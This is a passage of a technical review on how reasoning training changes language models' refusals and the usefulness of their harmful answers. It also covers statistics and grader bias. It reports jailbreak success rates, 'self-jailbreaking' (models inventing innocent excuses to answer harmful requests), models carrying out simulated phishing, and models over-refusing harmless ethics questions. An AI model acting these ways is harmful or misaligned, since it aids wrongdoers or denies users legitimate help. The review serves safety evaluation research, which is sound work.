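Judges also agree much more about refusals than about harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label every reply. The refusal rates from the two judges on harmless prompts correlated at 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but the rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mainly about replies with disclaimers or indirect help. This favours counting refusals directly to measure a model's willingness to comply.

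#### Comparing the same prompts before and after

Because both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts that the model refused before training and answered after it, and c the number that went the other way. With N prompts,

change in p = (b − c)/N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

The invented model answers 50 of 200 requests before training and 100 after. If it answers 60 requests only after training (b) and 10 only before (c), the share answered rises by 0.25, with a standard error of 0.038 and a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.32. Treating the two sets of replies as independent would give a wider interval, from 0.16 to 0.34.

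When each prompt has several replies, the evaluator averages the replies to each prompt, then repeatedly draws random samples of prompts and recalculates the change in refusal rate. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Sampling individual replies instead would make the interval too narrow, because ten replies to one prompt give less information than one reply to each of ten prompts.

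Detecting small changes takes many prompts. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per run, which was enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more in its combined score.

### A steep rise after mathematics and code training

Yong and Bach sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to nine reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to their non-reasoning counterparts. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, without seeing the chain of thought. Yong and Bach counted a rating of 2 or more as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on every non-reasoning model and 60% to 95% of the time on the reasoning models.

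This measures willingness only approximately. Under the judge's instructions, a reply scores 1 if it refuses or adds almost nothing to the request, and 2 if it contains a single useful detail or vague guidance. A model that went from useless answers to slightly useful ones would therefore appear to have stopped refusing.

That can't explain most of the rise, because it would require the starting models to have attempted more than half of the requests and failed at nearly all of them.

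A retraining experiment also suggests that attacks succeed more often after reasoning training because the model refuses less often. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into s1.1-7B. The attack success rate was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the safety examples, and accuracy on mathematics and science questions did not fall. If better reasoning had caused the rise in attack success, a model that reasoned equally well should have kept the high rate.

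This training started afresh from the chat model, so the 50 examples prevented the loss of refusals rather than repairing it. A Llama version did slightly less well, at 8.1%. The main evaluation used only harmful prompts and reasoning benchmarks, so it wouldn't show whether the new models also refused more harmless requests.

### Where refusal fails in the reasoning

Yong and Bach's explanation is that the model makes innocent assumptions that the user never stated, which they call *self-jailbreaking*. When asked for help with a theft, it might assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defences, and answer on that basis. It may also treat the request as fiction or assume that the act is legal somewhere.

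In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought first correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the reasoning models also labelled requests as unsafe with 95–99% accuracy, but this is weaker evidence that they recognised harm than it looks. Every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

To find out whether the innocent readings cause compliance, Yong and Bach analysed 102 cases in s1.1-7B. They measured two patterns in the network's internal activity, one associated with complying and one with judging a request harmful. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer offered an excuse, both changes were close to zero. Artificially strengthening the harmfulness pattern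 brought refusals back.

Self-jailbreaking explains only part of the problem, since it appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. An excuse also doesn't always lead to an answer. About 37% of the safe replies from the retrained s1.1-7B followed reasoning that contained one. Yong and Bach found that the safety examples had made the model less compliant in general, which may be why these excuses no longer led to an answer.

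Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the failure later in the reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse, then applied it at each point in the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned reasoning models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small share of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Disabling about 3% of them cut attack success rates to below 10%.

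These two accounts partly conflict. If innocent readings gradually move a model toward compliance, its predicted chance of refusal should fall as they accumulate, not hold steady until the end. The measurements may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on the final token of each sequence, so it may be less reliable in the middle of a chain of thought. They also examined average curves, which could hide earlier declines on particular prompts.

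*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* sorts 2,844 reasoning traces by how the model approached the decision. When the model treated the decision as difficult and weighed both sides, it responded correctly to 81% of prompts in both the harmful and harmless sets. When it assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, it responded correctly to 97% of harmless prompts but only 61% of harmful ones. These results don't prove that deliberation improves the decision, because the models may have deliberated more over certain prompts.

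Removing the reasoning has had opposite effects in different models. Yin and colleagues cut short the reasoning of two distilled models and found that they refused more. But when o4-mini followed an instruction to answer directly, its score for telling harmful from harmless prompts fell from 0.45 to 0.22. OpenAI has trained related models to reason about its safety rules, and a model with that training may need its chain of thought to refuse well.

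### What the reinforcement-learning average hides

Cho and colleagues compared six models trained by RLVR, and two trained on reasoning traces, with their starting models. They gave the models 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies. The share of harmful replies fell by an average of 0.032 after RLVR (95% interval 0.023 to 0.041) and rose by 0.2475 after supervised training on reasoning traces.

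The runs differ widely, which the averages do not show. The table combines the runs' results for the five datasets, weighting each dataset by its number of prompts. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raw | RLVR on mathematics, REINFORCE++ algorithm | 0.598 | 0.394 | −0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raw | RLVR on mathematics, GRPO algorithm | 0.598 | 0.510 | −0.088 |
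| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | RLVR on mathematics | 0.260 | 0.286 | +0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 0.145 | 0.152 | +0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 0.145 | 0.169 | +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 0.098 | 0.138 | +0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised reasoning traces (OpenThinker) | 0.098 | 0.250 | +0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised reasoning traces (s1.1) | 0.098 | 0.441 | +0.343 |

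The six RLVR changes average −0.03, as published, but the decrease comes entirely from the two runs that began with the raw Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four runs rose by an average of 0.024. All three runs that began with a safety-trained model, which could start refusing less, ended with more harmful replies.

The clearest rise was on I-BeaverTails, the largest of the five datasets (1,000 prompts), where the harmful share for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 0.099 to 0.157. The widest possible paired interval for the increase, which assumes that the two versions failed on completely different prompts, is about 0.03 to 0.09. On the other four datasets, which have 418 prompts in total, the model's harmful share hardly changed.

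The falls in the raw model's HarmBench scores are hard to interpret because HarmBench marks both refusals and vague or irrelevant replies as "no", and Cho and colleagues did not report refusals separately. The model may have refused more often, or answered the requests less directly.

#### What the theory guarantees

A harmful request has no correct answer for the checker to reward, so every reply earns zero. Correctness and safety are then independent, and the proof by Cho and colleagues predicts no change. The measured rise in the 32B model must have a cause that the proof does not cover, most likely that all of a model's replies depend on the same weights.

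For cases where independence fails, they derive a limit:

|change in share of safe replies| ≤ √χ²

Here χ² measures how far training has shifted the model's probabilities from their original values. The limit is often too loose to help. The penalty for drifting was very small in their runs (β was 0.0001 or 0.001), so the ideal trained model would put nearly all its probability on the replies most likely to be correct. If those replies originally had a combined probability of 0.2, χ² is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and the limit is 2. A share can't change by more than 1, so a limit of 2 rules out nothing. The same is true whenever the original probability is below one half.

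#### A controlled test with arithmetic

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested reinforcement learning on two versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The versions differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were web text for one and text about safety for the other. Both then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, and afterward their refusal rates were about one percentage point apart.

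The researchers next trained both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding correct answers and penalizing drift. The two versions learned the task equally well, but the web-text version lost far more of its refusals of harmful prompts.

Lu and colleagues used the exact starting models and counted refusals, so their result is direct evidence that a verifiable reward can reduce refusals without any harmful training data. They labelled refusals by keyword matching, which agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of replies. The models were small and came from an early stage of pretraining, so their refusals may have been unusually fragile. The task was also much narrower than the mathematics and code that developers use.

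Non-reasoning training can also cause this loss. The same two versions lost 32.2 and 24.0 percentage points from ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. A study of reasoning training should ideally include a third model with the same amount of additional non-reasoning training.

### Refusals that rise on one task and fall on another

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares open chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning versions made by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning with GRPO, or distillation from a stronger reasoning model. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers.

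| Refusal rate on | Chat models | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions about ethics | 0.52% | 82.73% | 15.77% | 32.00% |
| Questions about events after the training data ended | 24.52% | 77.39% | 16.66% | 8.15% |

Models trained by GRPO or distillation refused the ethics questions more often and the questions about recent events less often. The fine-tuned models refused most questions of both kinds, but when a prompt contained personal data and examples of protecting it, they disclosed the data in 82.72% of cases. The chat models disclosed it in 22.36% of cases and the distilled models in 5.12%.

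A general shift towards or away from refusing can't produce this pattern, so a refusal rate from one task is a poor guide to another. The first two tests are also weak evidence about misuse, because a model may decline a question about recent news simply because it doesn't know the answer. On adversarial prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, the safety score fell from 80% for chat models to 20% for distilled ones, but that score is one minus the attack success rate, so it can depend on the quality of the answers as well as on refusals.

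Kini and colleagues suggest that refusals change because training shifts the model's whole way of responding. They measured this shift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability. On prompts about toxicity, it was 345.65 for DeepScaleR, their GRPO example, and 357.40 for a distilled model of the same size. DeepScaleR's developers started from that distilled model, so DeepScaleR probably inherited most of its divergence. Its high figure is therefore not good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning causes little drift, and the Nemotron comparison has the same flaw.

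### Which results isolate willingness

| Study | What the researchers counted | Does it isolate willingness? |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Refusals of harmful prompts, from the exact starting model | Yes, except that an off-topic reply counts as a non-refusal |
| *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* | Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts | Yes, but most pairs differ in more than reasoning |
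| *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* | Refusals of ethics and news questions | Yes, but not for harmful requests |
| Yong and Bach | Answers rated 2 or more out of 5 | Mostly; useless answers count with refusals |
| Cho and colleagues | HarmBench yes-or-no verdicts | Mostly; feeble answers count with refusals |
| Cho and colleagues | Average harmfulness from 0 to 4 | No, this is a mixed score |

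Cho and colleagues' two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. For the model trained on code, the HarmBench rate on I-BeaverTails rose slightly, from 0.143 to 0.149, while average harmfulness fell from 1.45 to 1.20. The model may have given about as many harmful answers as before but milder ones, although the two classifiers could also be scoring the same answers differently.

### Why the findings conflict

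The choice of prompts and the cut-off for counting a reply as harmful affect the size of the change more than its direction. Yong and Bach compared s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that the share of harmful replies rose from below 5% to at least 60% after supervised training. They used only blatantly harmful requests and counted any reply with at least one useful detail. Cho and colleagues compared the same two models and found a rise from 10% to 44%. They included prompts on controversial topics such as immigration and used the HarmBench classifier, which does not count vague replies as harmful.

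A higher cut-off could have hidden much of the effect. In the 102 cases that Yong and Bach analysed closely, about 90% of the answers were rated exactly 3, so a cut-off of 4 would have counted them as safe.

The training method seems to matter more. The fairest comparison is on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, because Cho and colleagues tested one RLVR version and two supervised versions of it with the same prompts and classifier. The harmful share rose by 0.040 after RLVR, and by 0.152 and 0.343 after supervised training.

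But the RLVR version had also learned much less. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, whereas the supervised versions reached 93.2% and 91.6%. Reinforcement learning may preserve refusals better, or this run may have changed the model very little. A better test would train all the versions to the same accuracy before comparing their refusals.

Yong and Bach offer two models as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can cause the problem. Nemotron doesn't show this, because it was distilled before the reinforcement learning. UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL might, but they give its starting model only as "Qwen3", which could mean the raw or the safety-trained release. The arithmetic experiment is therefore less ambiguous evidence against the idea that RLVR leaves refusals intact.

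The measured change in refusals depends on what safety training the model had before, during and after reasoning training. A raw model refuses little to begin with, so the two raw Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs provide almost no evidence about whether RLVR erodes refusals, yet they determine whether Cho and colleagues' average is positive or negative. Safety training during or after reasoning training can hide a loss of refusals. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* reports that R1 refused 85% of harmful prompts and its distilled 32B version refused 65%, while both refused 8% of harmless ones. The paper attributes the difference to R1's reinforcement learning, but that training included a safety reward, and R1 is also about 20 times larger.

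The prompt format may also contribute. Cho and colleagues put each request in a bare template ending with an instruction to think step by step, without the layout that chat models see in training. When they tried another template on their 32B model, its harmfulness scores changed. A model that learned to refuse in one format may refuse less reliably in another, both before and after reasoning training, which would make the loss of refusals look smaller.

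The effect of token limits is harder to assess. Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens. The distilled R1 model in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* wrote traces averaging 4,729 characters, or very roughly 1,200 tokens, so a 500-token limit would have cut many of them short. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that shorter reasoning leads to more refusals, so the 60–95% range may be too low. But if a model uses its reasoning to apply safety rules, the same limit could reduce refusals. If the limit also covers the answer, a model may run out of tokens before it replies, and counting empty replies as refusals will make a model with long reasoning look safer. Running both versions at several limits and reporting the empty replies at each would show how much the limit matters.

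## Measuring how useful the harmful answers are

Counting refusals shows how many harmful requests a model answers after reasoning training. Evaluators have to grade the answers to find out whether they help a wrongdoer more than before. Lu, Fan and colleagues argue in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (2025) that, in theory, reasoning makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer but adds detail to the harmful answers it does give.

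### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Because q covers only answered requests, it can mislead when reasoning training changes which requests a model answers.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful prompts to a model before and after training. The old version answers 20 of them. The new version gives better answers to those 20 and also answers 40 harder prompts, though less well.

| Prompts | Average severity before | Average severity after |
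|---|---|---|
| 20 that both versions answer | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 40 that only the new version answers | refused | 0.40 |
| 40 that neither version answers | refused | refused |
| All answered prompts (q) | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The last figure is (20 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) / 60. Average severity falls from 0.70 to 0.53 even though the new version gave a better answer to every prompt that both versions answered, so an evaluator who looked only at q would conclude that training had made the model worse at harmful tasks. The evaluator could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If later safety training led the new version to refuse the 40 harder prompts again, q would rise from 0.53 to 0.80 even though the remaining answers had not changed.

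The remedy is to compare only the prompts that both versions answered. For each one, the evaluator subtracts the old score from the new score, then averages the differences:

change on shared prompts = (1/n) × sum of (new score − old score)

Here n is the number of shared prompts. In the example n is 20 and the result is 0.10, which correctly shows an improvement.

This comparison needs enough prompts that both models answered, and there are few of these when the starting model refuses nearly everything. In Yong and Bach's tests, attacks on the starting models succeeded on fewer than 5% of 313 prompts, so each pair of models has at most 15 prompts to compare. If the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for their average would be about ±0.14, too wide to detect an improvement of 0.10.

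The shared prompts are also unlikely to be typical. A well-guarded model tends to answer mild or ambiguous requests, so the comparison is least informative about the most serious ones. It gives no estimate for the 40 prompts that only the new version answers. Their severity of 0.4 might reflect new skill or skill the old version had but never showed.

Sampling each prompt several times enlarges the shared set, because a model that refuses nine times in ten will still usually give an answer or two to grade. As with refusals, the evaluator should average within each prompt before averaging across prompts. Developers can also test a *helpful-only model*, which they train without refusals and keep for internal use. Building one from each version being compared would produce answers to nearly every prompt.

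### Scoring answers singly or side by side

A grader can rate each answer on a rubric, or read two answers to the same prompt and pick the more harmful one. Evaluators need rubric scores to calculate p times q, because a pairwise choice shows which answer is more harmful but not by how much.

People find it hard to agree on absolute ratings of harm. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators score 100 replies. All three agreed on whether the model had refused in 84% of cases. They also rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and agreed on only 61% of replies even when ratings within one point of each other counted as agreement. On helpfulness, they agreed on 89%. Asking how much an answer would help someone may therefore work better than asking how harmful it is, although the helpfulness ratings also covered refusals, which annotators judged on clarity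 and politeness.

Pairwise comparisons produce much higher agreement. In *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 35 annotators ranked pairs of texts, and GPT-4o's rankings matched theirs 98.9% of the time for risk and 96.6% for how practical an answer was to carry out. Some of that agreement may come from easy pairs, such as a vague paragraph and a full set of instructions. A before-and-after study has to rank two answers that may be almost equally good. A sensible design uses the rubric to estimate the size of a change and a pairwise test on the same answers to check its direction.

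Pairwise judges used to favour whichever answer came first. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judge models pairs of identical answers and found that this bias had almost disappeared. Running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, is still a simple precaution. Even the paper's best configuration, which combined this swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, matched human preferences on only 71.0% of ordinary chat comparisons.

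Graders also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since they may expect a reasoning model to do better. Removing the model's name isn't enough if the chain of thought remains visible. Wu and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning from the judge changed a model's scores even when the final answers were identical.

### Length and formatting

Reasoning models often write longer and more structured answers, and many automatic graders reward length and structure regardless of content. Soumik measured this with pairs of answers that had the same content. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, one answer used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the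 other one, so an unbiased grader would score zero.

| Judge model | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who read 30 of the formatting pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Omissions misled the judges less than padding and polish did. When Soumik cut an answer short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

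*Reward models*, which developers train on human preferences to score replies, have similar biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and tested four reward models and three language-model judges. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all features, their preferences differed from those of the majority of three human raters in 39.4% of cases.

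The reward models' choices conflicted with human choices only about 15% of the time on structure, because people like structured answers too, but over 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. A harmful answer full of technical terms could therefore get a high severity score for seeming expert, and a vague one could get a high score for covering many topics, even if it said nothing usable.

Evaluators can measure some of these features directly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks and the symbols that mark bold text. With such counts for each shared prompt, an evaluator can fit

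difference in severity = a + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in formatting)

where a estimates how much the answers would differ if they had the same length and formatting.

This correction can remove too much. Complete instructions need more words than a fragment, so some of the extra length may come from the improvement the evaluator wants to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of correcting reward models for length lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them. Studies should therefore report the severity difference with and without the length correction.

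Another safeguard is to test the judge before using it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a benchmark called RM-Bench, which presents a better and a worse answer, each in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown. A judge that relies on appearance does well on the easy pairings but badly on the hard ones, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Evaluators could run the same test on harmless how-to questions, using pairs of answers where they already know which is better.

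### Scoring danger, usability and completeness

A single severity score can hide the difference between an answer that discusses something very dangerous too vaguely to act on and one that gives clear steps for a minor offence. Gao and colleagues use two separate scores, each from 0 to 3. *Risk level* covers ethical, legal and social harm, and *execution level* covers how feasible the answer is in practice.

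Risk level and execution level can move in opposite directions. Among the distilled R1 models, the 14-billion-parameter model had a lower average risk level than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (41.7 compared with 67.6 out of 100) but a slightly higher execution level (58.0 compared with 53.4).

These averages appear to include refusals. If they do, they still mix how severe a model's answers are with how willing it is to answer. The average execution level was 17.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 51.0 for the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. Keyword matching found no explicit refusal in 29.5% of the smaller model's replies and 79.6% of the larger model's. If refusals scored zero, the remaining replies averaged about 58 for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, so most of the threefold gap would come from refusals rather than from more usable answers.

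Completeness needs its own score, because a clear plan with a missing stage may be useless to a beginner but nearly sufficient for an expert. Graders also need to know the subject. In FUSE, specialists scored chemistry and biology answers much lower than the judge model did. Since experts are expensive, evaluators can have them grade both versions' answers to a random sample of shared prompts, shown in random order, and use a judge model for the rest. An expert's rating of how usable an answer looks still doesn't test whether each step is correct.

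### An early comparison of R1 and V3

In February 2025, Zhou and colleagues published one of the first studies to grade reasoning models' harmful answers separately from their refusals. They compared R1 with V3 and R1-70b with Llama 3.3, and defined the harmfulness of an unsafe answer as how much it helped with the malicious request.

On AIR-Bench, GPT-4o first labeled each reply safe or unsafe, counting it as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the request. Two reward models, ArmoRM and QRM, then scored the answers to questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. The reasoning models' answers were rated more helpful overall, including those of R1, which had given safe replies more often than V3.

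This design avoids the selection problem in the 100-prompt example. It also has plenty of data for R1 and V3, since their safety rates imply between about 550 and 2,750 shared questions. But it leaves out any question on which V3 tried to help and failed, because GPT-4o would have counted that reply as safe. If R1 succeeded on such a question, the comparison would not include the improvement.

The other test simulated phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick someone into giving up information or running malicious software. Each tested model held 200 conversations with another language model that played the victim. Llama 3.3 graded the attacker's persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5.

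| Measure | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, AIR-Bench | 38.8% | 51.6% | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Safe replies, requests for help with cyberattacks | 14.6% | 7.4% | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Safe replies, misuse of a code-running tool | 82.2% | 49.6% | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Conversations with no phishing attempt | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 2.58 | 3.78 | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Rapport | 1.70 | 1.86 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
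| Argumentation | 2.23 | 3.03 | 1.63 | 1.91 |
| Average phishing skill | 2.17 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.96 |

V3 and R1 attempted phishing in every conversation, so fewer refusals can't explain the rise in skill from V3's 2.17 to R1's 2.89. Nearly all of the gain was in persuasion and argumentation. In the Llama pair, refusals fell from 4% to zero and average skill rose from 1.61 to 1.96, with the largest gain in rapport. If refusals were scored as zero, the drop in refusals accounts for only about 0.07 of that 0.35-point rise.

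Refusals can distort a skill score. Zhou and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged just 0.15, but they didn't treat its score as comparable because it attempted phishing in only 5% of conversations.

The refusal measure is coarse, however. Zhou and colleagues counted a conversation as safe only if the model made no attempt in any turn. A model that held back for several turns before making an attempt would count the same as one that began at once, but might get a lower skill score. Some of V3's lower score could therefore reflect reluctance rather than less skill.

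R1 gave more safe replies than V3 on AIR-Bench, but fewer on both cybersecurity tests that measured refusals. "R1 is less willing and more capable" therefore describes its AIR-Bench results, not the model in general.

#### Whether the graders could have produced the result

Zhou and colleagues observed that the reasoning models' answers were usually more detailed and structured. Reward models tend to favour these features, so the AIR-Bench difference may partly reflect presentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested different reward models, so their figures don't show how large the bias was in ArmoRM or QRM. Adjusting for length and formatting would have helped.

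A bias toward lists and headings is less likely to have affected the phishing result, because conversations rarely use them. Answer length could still have affected it. Llama 3.3 had the strongest bias toward longer answers of Soumik's five judges, though Soumik measured choices between pairs of answers, which is a different task from rating a conversation from 0 to 5.

Llama 3.3, the grader, was also one of the models tested. If it favoured its own writing, its score of 1.61 is too high and the true gap between Llama 3.3 and R1-70b is larger than 0.35. This bias wouldn't directly explain the difference between R1 and V3, since Llama 3.3 wrote neither model's messages. Using an independent grader, or having people score a few dozen conversations, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

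#### Whether reasoning training caused it

Through distillation, R1-70b may have picked up R1's style and persuasive habits along with its reasoning, so its gain says little about RLVR.

RLVR also isn't the only difference between R1 and V3. R1's training included a helpfulness reward, which could directly teach a model to write answers that other reward models score highly, even if its reasoning hadn't improved.

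I find the phishing comparison the more convincing half of the study, because the models were almost equally willing to help and the difference in their performance was large. It is good evidence that R1 was better than V3 at this simulated task, but it doesn't establish that reasoning training was the reason or that R1 would be as persuasive to real people.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Few studies have directly replicated this kind of comparison, because later studies have mostly counted refusals or harmful answers. For example, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) scores each reply by the share of four classifiers that label it a refusal.

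Some models, including the Qwen3 family, let users turn reasoning off. Comparing the two modes holds the model's size, data and safety training constant, unlike comparing R1 with V3. But both modes use weights that have already been through reasoning training, so the comparison measures what writing out the reasoning adds to an answer, which is only part of what the training may have changed.

Turning a model's reasoning off doesn't fully remove it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on a competition mathematics exam. The model scored 63% with reasoning on and 24% with it off. It wrote 11,394 tokens (pieces of words) per answer with reasoning on, but still wrote 4,062 with it off, far more than a direct answer needs. Comparing a model with reasoning on and off may therefore understate the effect of reasoning.

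The findings also conflict. Gao and colleagues report that turning reasoning on made answers riskier in the smallest Qwen3 model, safer and less practical to carry out in mid-sized models, and riskier again in the largest, which they attribute to a strong tendency to help. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found more harmful answers with reasoning on at all three sizes it tested, using 2,000 harmful prompts and a classifier called Llama Guard:

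| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The two studies used different prompts and judges, so each result could hold for its own test. Neither study isolates the severity of the harmful answers. In the mid-sized models that Gao and colleagues tested, practicality fell as refusals rose, which could be just because refusals made up more of the replies.

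Wu and colleagues compared two separately trained releases of Qwen3-30B, an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. The instruction-following version answered 20.3% of harmful requests with innocent-sounding wording, and the reasoning version answered 18.1%. A combined score for harmful answers and excessive refusals, where higher is worse, nonetheless rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The score is the average of two terms, each a rate multiplied by a rating, so harmful answers can account for at most 0.09 of the reasoning version's score. The rise came mainly from refusals of harmless requests, which went from 38.2% to 57.5%, so it doesn't establish whether the harmful answers became more useful.

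### Training that makes unsafe answers milder

OpenAI's work on safe-completions, published in August 2025, shows that developers can reduce severity without teaching a model to refuse more. Yuan and colleagues trained models with a reward of

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully helpful answer that seriously breaks the safety policy earns 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview with useful alternatives might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The reward therefore favours withholding dangerous detail over refusing outright, and the penalty for an unsafe answer grows with the seriousness of the violation.

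The researchers compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, but those models also differ in many other ways. They also ran a controlled experiment with two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. Both had the same architecture, non-safety training data and amount of safety training.

The researchers gave the models about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four replies to each. A reasoning model labelled every reply safe or unsafe, then rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4. They report the severity of unsafe replies as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. They didn't give the severity grader OpenAI's safety policy, so it could rate the likely harm independently of the rules the models had learned.

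In both comparisons, safe-completion training reduced the share of unsafe answers rated moderate or high in severity and increased the share rated low or negligible. The largest published difference comes from 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Only 3.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated high.

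The controlled pair supports the claim that this didn't depend on more refusals. The two models were about equally safe on malicious prompts, but the safe-completion model's safe replies scored more than a point higher on helpfulness. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, so this model was giving fewer bare refusals and offering more cautions, alternatives and general information. It gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained model to malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably milder.

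These severity figures have the same weakness as q, because each model's unsafe answers may come from different prompts. If safe-completion training eliminated the worst answers and left the mild ones unchanged, the average severity of unsafe answers would fall even though none of the remaining answers had become milder. The model would still be safer, but only the set of requests that received unsafe answers would have changed. Yuan and colleagues also give severity as a share of all replies, which avoids this problem but combines severity with the rate of unsafe answers.

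A human evaluation helps because reviewers compared both models' replies to the same 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five people reviewed each pair without knowing which model had written which reply, and rated every reply from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe).

| Comparison | Ratings of 2 or 3, refusal training | Ratings of 2 or 3, safe-completions | Fall in ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
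| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 33% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 50% |

In the controlled pair, unsafe ratings (0 or 1) fell from 13% to 10% of replies, a drop of about 23%. Ratings of 0, the worst, fell by a third, so their share of unsafe replies shrank by roughly an eighth. For the released models, that share shrank by about a quarter. Both estimates of the change in share are rough because the published percentages are rounded. Reviewers applied their own idea of safety and had a background in general knowledge work, so their ratings are weaker evidence about technical subjects.

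All four models in this study could reason, so the study doesn't test what reasoning training does. It is relevant because safety training can change q directly. If a developer adds reasoning training and safe-completion training together, answers to harmful requests may become milder while the model becomes more capable of writing dangerous ones. An evaluator who sees severity fall on shared prompts can conclude that the released model's answers are less useful for harm, but would need to test a version without the safety training to learn what the model can do.

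## Testing whether the added detail is correct

Severity ratings measure how useful an answer looks, but a detailed, plausible answer can still be false. Instructions for repairing a clock might name every part and sound expert, but the clock won't run if they give the wrong position for one gear.

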